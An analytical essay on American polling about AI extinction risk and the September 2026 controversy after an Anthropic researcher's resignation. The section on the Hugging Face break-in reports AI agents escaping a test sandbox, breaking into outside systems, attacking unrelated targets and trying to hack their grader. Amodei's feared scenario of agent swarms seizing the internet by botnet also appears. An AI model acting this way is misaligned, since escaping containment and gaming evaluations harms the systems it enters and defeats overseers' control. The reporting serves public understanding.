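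None of these surveys put extinction on the same list as privacy, but a March 2026 YouGov survey about technology came close. *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 84% of respondents were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 79% about children's development. About half as many (41%) were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

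### How opinion has changed

Most long-running polls ask about AI in general. Each year Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The latest survey, from 22 to 28 June 2026, is in *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
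|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was new. The overall share of people who are concerned has since moved by no more than two points, despite the extinction statement, deepfakes and chatbot lawsuits. But Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that concern among young adults had kept climbing.

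Gallup and Bentley University asked whether AI does more harm than good and found a different trend. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share choosing more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among people aged 18 to 29, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. A person can feel uneasy about AI the whole time and still change their mind about whether it does more harm than good, for instance after finding a chatbot useful and then failing to find a first job.

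Concern about AI ending humanity has grown almost entirely among liberals since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about it rose from 42% to 61% over those three years, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Pew's question about daily life shows an earlier stage of the same reversal. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a reprint of Pew's text on the blog prorevnews, says that Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but by the June survey it describes, the parties were level, at 50% and 51%.

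One possible explanation is that people take their cue from politicians they trust. President Trump has promoted AI and played down its dangers, which may reassure his supporters and worry his opponents. Liberals may also distrust technology companies more now that some tech leaders are close to the administration. No poll described here tests either explanation.

The size of the party gap depends on the question. In September 2026 Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast, but Harris voters were only 10 points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious", a gap of 24 points.

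The partisan divide over AI regulation is still mild by American standards. In its spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

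### Before and after 8 September 2026

The news about AI became much more alarming around 8 September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction. Polls from before and after that date therefore need separating. The Pew, Gallup and Annenberg figures above all come from before it. After it came a run of polls in three weeks:

- Politico's, on 13 to 15 September
- CBS News's, which appeared on 18 September
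- the Economist and YouGov's, on 18 to 21 September
- AP-NORC's, on 24 to 28 September
- Quinnipiac's, which appeared on 30 September.

Measuring whether the September news frightened people requires asking the same question, in the same words, shortly before and shortly after it. Some coverage did describe a rise in fear. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared on 22 September, and YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in a title that week.

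The closest measure comes from Quinnipiac, which has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. The figure was 53% at the end of September, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. Opinion had worsened well before the resignation, and the September news made no visible difference to answers on this question.

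That is weak evidence about extinction, though. The two polls are six months apart, so a fall over the summer could have hidden a rise in September. The question also asks about daily life, and a person may think AI could end the world and still find it useful day to day. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be the right one to use, but the March release, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports only that 80% were concerned about AI in general. Comparing that 80% with September's 73% would wrongly suggest that concern had fallen, because the two figures come from different questions.

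YouGov's comparison does use the same subject, the end of humanity, but it starts in 2023, so it can't separate one month's change from three years' change. Fear of extinction may well have jumped in September, but none of these series allows a real before-and-after comparison.

Both Annenberg surveys were done before September, but they make a good comparison because 1,241 people answered in both spring and summer. Their views on regulation barely changed in those four months, while opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, a change much too large to put down to chance. Americans changed their minds faster about data centres that year than about any other aspect of AI.

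### How wording makes the number

Depending on the poll, between 17% and 73% of Americans think AI or technology might finish us off.

| Poll | What people agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | It is "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
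| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Timing may explain some of the spread, since two of these polls came before the September news. But the highest and lowest figures both come from September, and the 17% and the 63% come from the same question in the same poll.

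People can agree most easily when they need only be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. Someone who accepted AI researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction could be somewhat concerned, but would have to deny that extinction was likely. That person could consistently be among the 73% who were concerned and not among the 27% who thought extinction likely.

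The YouGov figure is odd because AI is a technology, so anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should also be concerned that a technology will. Yet far fewer people expressed concern when asked the broader question. The difference in wording probably matters, since "will cause the end" is a stronger claim than "could potentially threaten". People may also have been thinking of phones and social media when they read "technology".

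For Politico's poll, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults to rate the risk that AI could destroy humanity. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% chose almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Together they make up the 63%, but the largest group chose the mildest of the three ratings, and without it the total is 37%. The poll did not define a moderate risk, so it could mean one chance in three or one in fifty.

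Headlines left out the scale on which respondents rated the risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described people who saw a risk as fearing it. Landymore's headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), went further, although the article itself reported the moderate category accurately and noted that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

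A middle option can change a result just as much. Gallup found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, against 53% in Quinnipiac's September poll, which makes Gallup's respondents look much more relaxed. But Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% took that option. Only 9% thought it did more good. Among people who took a side, harm led by 81 to 19 in Gallup's poll and by 61 to 39 in Quinnipiac's, so by that measure Gallup's respondents were the gloomier ones. (The questions also differ in scope, since only Quinnipiac's was about daily life.)

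Support for a pause also depends on the options a poll offers. Politico offered two positions, and 48% agreed that AI is good enough and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Campaigners who cite Politico's 48% as support for a halt are probably counting many people who would have accepted a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

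CBS also found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac asked people to compare their concern about autonomous agents with their concern about misuse, and only a third were more concerned about agents. The CBS question let people worry about agents in addition to anything else. Advocates can make the fear of rogue AI look like a majority or a minority view by choosing which question format to use.

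Campaign groups sometimes write questions that are hard to answer with a no. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave developing nuclear and biological weapons and blackmailing users as examples. Of the respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Anyone who thinks such uses are possible has to answer yes, even if they think them very unlikely, so it is surprising that 37% didn't.

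### People without an opinion

Many people have never thought hard about whether AI will kill them. Half of Americans have thought about AI's long-term effects with some frequency, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), yet a majority are concerned about them. Some of those who are concerned must have formed their view more or less on the spot.

How people with no real view appear in poll results depends on whether the pollster lets them answer "not sure". Eileen Yam of Pew told the podcast 80,000 Hours that Pew often offers that option, and that around a fifth of people choose it on some questions about AI. In Pew's February survey, 13% were unsure how AI would affect society and 19% how it would affect them. In Quinnipiac's poll, by contrast, only 2% had no opinion on whether AI might threaten human survival, which is a much harder question.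 Many people with no real view probably chose "somewhat concerned", since that commits them to very little.

Polling firms also recruit people in different ways. AP-NORC and Annenberg invite randomly selected people to join a panel. YouGov draws on people who signed up themselves, often after seeing an advertisement, and then balances the sample. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a forum post about YouGov's 2023 results, suggested that such volunteers are more comfortable online than most people, which may have raised the number worried about AI. This objection matters less for YouGov's trend among liberals if the firm recruited the same way each time.

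When a pollster asks an open question about AI, extinction comes up only if the respondent thinks of it. The polling firm Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* uses long spoken answers for this reason, and argues that a multiple-choice question reduces people's doubts and contradictions to a single data point. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, gave this kind of answer to the Associated Press. His main concern was his job, and he described self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. A survey could have recorded him as "very concerned" about jobs, but he might also have ticked "somewhat concerned" about human survival if asked, and the two answers would have looked much the same in the results.

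Closed questions can also leave out a danger. Yam said Pew would not use the term "algorithmic bias" with the general public because it is too technical. That is sensible survey design, but pollsters seldom mention biased software, the harm critics have studied longest, and this is partly why it seldom appears among the public's fears.

### Agreeing with a risk and voting on it

Politicians respond less to how many people think something is dangerous than to how many care about it more than other issues. Researchers call this salience, and Trippenbach and colleagues treat it as a main reason for campaigners to engage the public. Pollsters measure it by asking people to choose between issues. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), for instance, had voters pick the biggest and second-biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16. With two picks each, an average of 12.5%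 of voters would pick any given issue.

AI ranks low when polls ask voters to name their top political issues. Only 6% of the 3,008 voters in The Argument's poll put it in their top two. In all, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and Jain reports that 25% thought so but did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. The other 4% who ranked AI in their top two did not think extinction likely and presumably had another reason, such as jobs. Allowing for rounding, people who thought extinction likely were hardly more likely than anyone else to rank AI that high.

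The poll's title exaggerates in saying that these voters "don't care". A voter can care about an issue that is only their third priority out of twenty. They may also think that extinction is a long way off, or that no politician can prevent it. Some may not have meant "likely" seriously, since saying it to a pollster has no consequences. Jain himself expects opinion to move quickly if the danger becomes real. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

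Other polling makes AI look more important. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose Research found AI to be a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Both findings can be true if most voters choose the cost of living or a few other large issues, because AI could then outrank abortion with a small share of responses. Gizmodo describes the voters Blue Rose polled as worried about the economy, which again suggests that fears about livelihoods give AI more political weight than fears of extinction do.

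Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither could do a good job (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). An NBC News poll had found similar distrust in March, according to The Washington Times (2026). Voters can rank an issue low because they don't care about it, or because it doesn't help them choose between candidates.

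Data centres are the exception, since a county board can approve or refuse one. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) noted in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the November midterms.

### Support for rules

Most people want AI regulated, whatever they fear from it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Some 91% considered guardrails for AI very or somewhat important. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% put innovation first.

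Quinnipiac was right to mention a downside of safety standards, but slower development was a poor choice, because 77% of respondents in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway. A tougher question would be whether people would accept more expensive software or a Chinese lead in AI. The prospect of a Chinese lead might not change many minds, however, since slightly fewer than half of respondents in the AP-NORC poll considered competing with China a high priority for the government's AI policy.

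The Annenberg surveys asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In the spring 65% chose too little, and in the summer 68% did, an increase that could be due to chance. Only 8% chose too much in each survey. By the summer, majorities in both parties chose too little, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports a rise from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026 on a similar question.

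Support for rules extends beyond people who fear AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 83% of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative thought the government had done too little, as did 57% of those who expected equal good and bad and 43% of those who expected a very positive effect.

The polls are less clear about which rules people want. "Independent safety standards" could mean testing AI for the ability to build weapons or checking hiring software for bias, and respondents could have had either in mind. When AP-NORC asked about separate aims, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers. Support was therefore similar for an aim of people who fear loss of control and an aim of their critics. But respondents could call everything important,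 so the result is little evidence of how they would divide a budget.

### Experts and other countries

Experts and the public both rank misuse near the top of their concerns about AI. Job loss was not in the top five for the specialists Saeri and colleagues consulted, but it is usually close to the top in polls of the public. Part of the reason is that Saeri and colleagues asked people who study AI risk about the next five years, while pollsters ask people with jobs about their country's future. A risk researcher can regard mass unemployment as bad but survivable, while a 58-year-old truck driver has more reason to worry about it.

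The two groups' views on how likely extinction is are harder to compare, because the 5% median from AI researchers is a probability, while the public's answers are mostly degrees of concern. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll could all agree with the researchers, or think the danger ten times greater. The 17% who told Politico that AI was almost certain to pose such a danger go beyond what most researchers believe, unless they were agreeing only that AI *could* destroy humanity, which is how the reports phrase it.

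Americans are unusually negative about AI. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that most consider its present effect on society mixed, but 35% call it negative and only 10% positive. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. People in fast-growing economies may associate new technology with rising incomes, while people in rich ones have more to lose from it, but a survey of attitudes can't establish the cause.

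These differences concern AI in general, and there are few comparable figures on extinction or misuse from outside the rich English-speaking countries. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review by the AI policy research centre GovAI, found mixed evidence even for Britain and the United States on whether people were more positive or negative about AI and how that was changing. It warned against generalising from those two countries to the rest of the world.

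## How the two framings are used in public debate

The alarm that pollsters were trying to measure in September 2026 began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". He had spent three years at OpenAI and about two months at Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but were racing to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought that preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

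### Eight days in September

Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science at Anthropic and had not resigned, replied within hours that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. But he considered the risk from current models low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Like people who make the "not AGI" argument, Hubinger thinks today's models are not the main danger, but he still considers the matter urgent.

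That weekend, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident of July, in which OpenAI models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the AI start-up's systems. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be catastrophic but far short of extinction.

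He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and wants governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

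Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call to slow down. Sunil reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026) that Altman named two dangers in the same statement. People could lose control of the future to AI, or one person or company could use a very powerful AI to force its worldview on everyone else.

In Washington, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 13 September, however, President Trump described the end of humanity as one of the "things that won't happen". He argued against heavy regulation, saying that America led China by only about a year. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!)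 PRESIDENT". The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he called efforts to restrict AI part of a "sick conspiracy".

Vice President Vance was more careful. On 14 September he told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging for regulation, which looked to him like a Trojan horse, but he also wanted to "regulate smartly" (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, 2026). His best-known remarks came from the All-In podcast, and newspapers around the world carried them on 16 September. He rejected a "one-world governance structure" for AI and told the companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop" (Times of Oman, *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026).

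Vance's challenge to executives who warn about their own products was fair. But a company that stops alone loses customers to competitors who carry on, and according to Coxon, Anthropic keeps racing for this reason. The companies could slow down together, but agreeing to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. By telling the companies to solve the problem without the government, Vance made it harder for them to do what he asked.

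Vance also complained that Anthropic's newest models included a powerful hacking tool, and that companies desperate to defend themselves against it could not get access to it. A developer that restricts such a tool to stop criminals from using it also denies it to some of their victims. This part of his argument was about misuse, so it would matter just as much if no AI ever acted on its own.

### Why this warning spread

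Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in 2023 and issued much the same warning as Coxon, but Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for Fortune, thought it might be the first AI warning to break into the mainstream. A friend who covers arts and culture for a local news outlet asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

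Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, explained the difference in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He wrote that people had been striking matches about AI risk for years, but the ground, meaning the public, was damp until 2026. The Hugging Face break-in and advances such as an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had persuaded people outside the industry that AI might concern them. Forlini adds worries about jobs and data centres. Coxon then told a frightening story, which Lambert considers the simplest kind.

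The public's readiness to worry cannot be the whole explanation, because a more senior person had given a warning a few days earlier without the same effect. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer. Sloan (2026) quoted the passage in *Pacing consensus* on 6 September, when the public was presumably as ready to worry as it would be on the 8th. Coxon's bluntness probably mattered as much as the timing. Pachocki had written about shared safety standards and international coordination, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and a colleague who was still at Anthropic publicly agreed.

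Some of the post's reach was planned. Coxon had given The Wall Street Journal an exclusive story before he posted, and Lambert suspects that he also asked safety campaigners to share the post. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Parker Thayer, a researcher whom Ough quotes in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026), examined which accounts amplified the post in its first minutes. He concluded that it was the start of a sophisticated public relations operation to help Democrats regulate AI, and Elon Musk called it a "psy op".

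Lambert interpreted similar facts as ordinary media work that succeeded beyond anyone's expectations. His reading is more plausible, because campaigners routinely brief a newspaper in advance and ask friends to share a post, and most such posts get little attention. Planning may explain the first hour, but not why so many people with no connection to the campaigners kept sharing the post.

### What people made of the Hugging Face break-in

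Nearly everyone in the controversy used the Hugging Face break-in as evidence. Coxon cited it when CNN asked him how AI could lead to extinction. Amodei stressed that after the agents got out, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them.

Ball reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributed the escape to a lack of proper security at OpenAI. She pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off for the test and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that the operators could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention.

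If Ball is right, the break-in was not a loss of control, because people could still have stopped it. But that condition is hard to meet when thousands of agents work through the night, faster than anyone can read their logs. Mitchell and Amodei can also both be right, since negligence could explain how the agents got out but not why they went on to carry out the break-in.

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents in July, it described them more as operational failures than as alignment failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, according to Hall (2026), in the Scientific American article *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

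The security specialists Hall interviewed treated the recorded incidents as problems to fix. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, called them "security incidents". He would not predict the future, and he admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own job. But he thought that if the immediate risk is agents touching systems they should not, better security might be the more attainable place to start. For example, checking that a test network has no route to the internet does not require a theory of the model's goals.

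Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less sure that existing methods would be enough. Defenders developed them against human attackers, who need sleep, and she expects 10,000 coordinated agents to find a way in eventually. In August more than 100 organisations, including Trail of Bits, HackerOne and Anthropic, had signed an open letter from OpenAI calling for collective action on cyberdefence, which they could do without agreeing about extinction.

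### "This is hypothetical"

Trump and Ball both regard extinction by AI as a fantasy, but they want opposite policies. Trump concludes that AI needs no limits other than himself. Ball considers the dangers of AI "real and present" and wants urgent legislation against fraud, child sexual abuse imagery, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes that undermine elections. Lambert also thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. But he believes that AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, deserve debate, and that dismissing them because they haven't happened yet is harmful.

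The claim that extinction is hypothetical does not by itself imply anything about what the law should be. To conclude that AI should not be regulated, a speaker also has to believe that AI does no other harm worth regulating, that existing laws already deal with it, or that new rules would do too much damage. Trump relies mainly on the last of these, since he thinks rules would help China catch up. That is a serious argument about competition, but it would apply equally to rules against deepfakes. It also doesn't depend on whether extinction is hypothetical, because a country could fall behind just as easily by regulating a real danger.

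Trump did not hold to his own standard either, because he counted harms that had not happened yet. In the post about guardrails, he boasted that his administration had stopped people in AI, including Amodei, from doing "bad, or potentially bad," things.

Amodei's view of 2023 resembles Andrew Ng's argument about overpopulation on Mars. He thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He sees the models of 2026, however, as an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes an extra year or two would now be worthwhile.

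He overlooks that governments could also have used a pause to write laws and hire inspectors, which did not require more capable models. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that nearly three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT and California's passage of SB 53, a fairly light transparency law. The same article criticises Amodei for wanting transparency first and binding rules later, even though he warns that binding rules might be necessary within a year. It argues that if he is right about the danger, he should already be pushing for stronger regulation.

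People who agree on who is to blame can also disagree about policy. In 2023 Timnit Gebru and her colleagues blamed AI's harms on the people who build it, and Vance did much the same when he told executives to "look inward". But Gebru and her colleagues wanted laws to hold companies to account, while Vance wanted companies to restrain themselves. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares some of Vance's suspicion. He thinks Trump is foolish to believe that AI needs no regulation, but he does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

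### What each speaker stands to gain

An interest does not make an argument wrong, but it can explain why someone prefers one framing.

| Speaker | Usual framing | Policy it supports | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Loss of control, along with misuse | Outside evaluators, an agreed slower pace, the same rules for competitors | Rules that smaller rivals cannot afford; sharing the blame if something goes wrong |
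| Staff who warn | Extinction by a future superintelligence | A slowdown or temporary ban | Influence over a field they have worked in for years |
| Critics of the industry | Present harms, for which companies are responsible | Laws on fraud, deepfakes, copyright and bias | Readers, reputation and research money |
| Opponents of regulation | Extinction as fantasy; the race with China | Few new rules | Investments, economic growth, elections |
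| Security specialists | Break-ins that have already happened | Better isolation and monitoring, shared defences | Selling those services |

The usual charge against company leaders is regulatory capture, in which firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Suppose a safety regime costs $50 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue could easily afford that, but a start-up with $30 million could not. The established company might welcome the regime even if it did nothing for safety. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of benefiting in this way. Vance, however, told the podcast that everyone he knew considered Amodei earnest, and that Amodei's position was "not about regulatory capture".

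AI companies have commercial reasons to want government action. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI executives privately warned Washington that summer about Chinese firms, alleging that these firms were closing the gap by illicitly "distilling" American models, or training their own systems on the American models' output. Jensen Huang of Nvidia published an industry open letter in July, amid talk of banning open models. He had an interest too, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models as well as to the large laboratories.

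A better test of sincerity is whether a speaker proposes something against their own interests. Amodei's first step does carry some risk for Anthropic, because embedded evaluators could report embarrassing incidents, and Anthropic accepted it without waiting for its competitors. The risk is smaller if Anthropic can decide what the public learns, as it did when it redacted most of the key evidence in METR's October assessment.

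Critics also argue that fear attracts investors. The American Bazaar, for which Sunil writes, reported that AI stocks fell after the executives called for a slowdown, but a fall over a day or two is only weak evidence against that argument. Ough describes sceptics who expected the companies' enormous share offerings to go ahead as planned. Anthropic's did, on 19 November, and Associated Press called it the biggest ever. This shows that the alarm did not put investors off for long, but not that Anthropic would have raised less without it.

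Market incentives may also weaken good intentions, so an executive can sincerely fear extinction and still run a company that makes it more likely. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) recall that the founders of both companies feared what unrestrained corporations would do with AI, and argue that market incentives then turned both into corporations that put investors' money ahead of the public interest.

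Critics suspect staff who warn about AI because of their networks. Thayer noted that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who fund groups that warn of extinction, are also investors in Anthropic. They say they invested to help steer a more careful company. Coxon gave up his job and accused his employer of recklessness, which is unlikely to raise its share price. Lambert believes that Coxon acted in good faith but that people at the leading laboratories, Anthropic above all, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. People with no financial motive can still be wrong because their colleagues all share their views.

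Opponents of regulation have interests of their own. In August David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Vance may be thinking of the next presidential election. Galbraith (2026) describes his half-sceptical stance in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. The stance lets Vance appeal to voters who distrust AI companies without asking his party to accept new rules.

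### What journalists asked, and what they left out

The earlier finding that existential risk appeared in only about 7% of articles on AI's harms is based on coverage up to October 2024, so it can't show how journalists divided their attention in September 2026. Fox, CNN, PBS and NBC all covered Coxon's warning within days. Most complaints about the press that month concerned the quality of the questions.

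Writing in the British magazine Prospect, Ball argued that interviewers let the warnings pass unexamined. When Coxon used the Hugging Face incident to explain to CNN how extinction could happen, Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether he had any other evidence. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had reached his figure of more than 10%. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god". Forlini wanted more evidence from Coxon, who had published no emails or screenshots and had not described any occasion on which managers ignored a warning, which left regulators with little to act on.

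Some coverage also emphasized only half of Hubinger's view. TechSpot put his estimate directly under the headline but didn't mention until most of the way down the article that he thought the risk from current models was low. Someone who read only the top could easily conclude that an Anthropic scientist considered today's chatbots deadly.

Word choice also affected the story. Many reports said the OpenAI models had "gone rogue", which Ball thinks makes software sound like a serial killer. He found the same problem in an independent report that OpenAI had commissioned, which described agents as "recruiters" and "coordinators" but did not treat the company as an actor with its own norms and duties. The experiment by Hou and colleagues found that a single exposure to human-like language does little to shift blame away from developers, so the wording may matter less to readers than Ball fears.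 It can still affect which questions journalists think to ask.

Ball claims more broadly that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else, but his own history of the idea suggests otherwise. He traces it through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI. The industry didn't invent the story, but it took it up and gave it a far larger audience.

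He is more convincing on expertise. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented that the news cycle was determining who counted as an expert. People who train language models learn a lot about the models but much less about how electricity grids fail or how governments respond to emergencies, and a forecast of extinction depends on all of these. Scientific American's interviews with security specialists show what a wider choice of experts can add. Insiders do have the advantage of having seen models the public has not.

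### From "safety" to "security" in official language

Governments changed their vocabulary well before September 2026. The first major international summit on AI, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also mentioned bias and privacy, so the declaration covered both sides of the dispute.

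The Paris summit in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and its successor in Delhi in February 2026 was called the AI Impact Summit. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that Vance told the Paris summit the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. This was the Trojan horse argument, though he did not use that phrase until a year and a half later, about Amodei and his peers. He also spoke of AI's danger as one of misuse. While visiting Les Invalides during his time in Paris, he compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which was dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones.

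A few days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The change favoured deliberate harms over harms from ordinary use. It was not a move from distant dangers to present ones, since bias, which the institute gave up, is a present harm, as are fraud and abuse imagery. The institute also kept working on misalignment, and later in 2025 it launched a fund for alignment research.

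The United States similarly renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Some officials then changed their minds because of new models. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had proved AI models to be tools of "national strategic consequence" because of their hacking ability, and that biological risks might come next and the risks of autonomous AI soon after. Platformer reported that the administration, which had all but sneered at AI safety a year earlier, was reconsidering.

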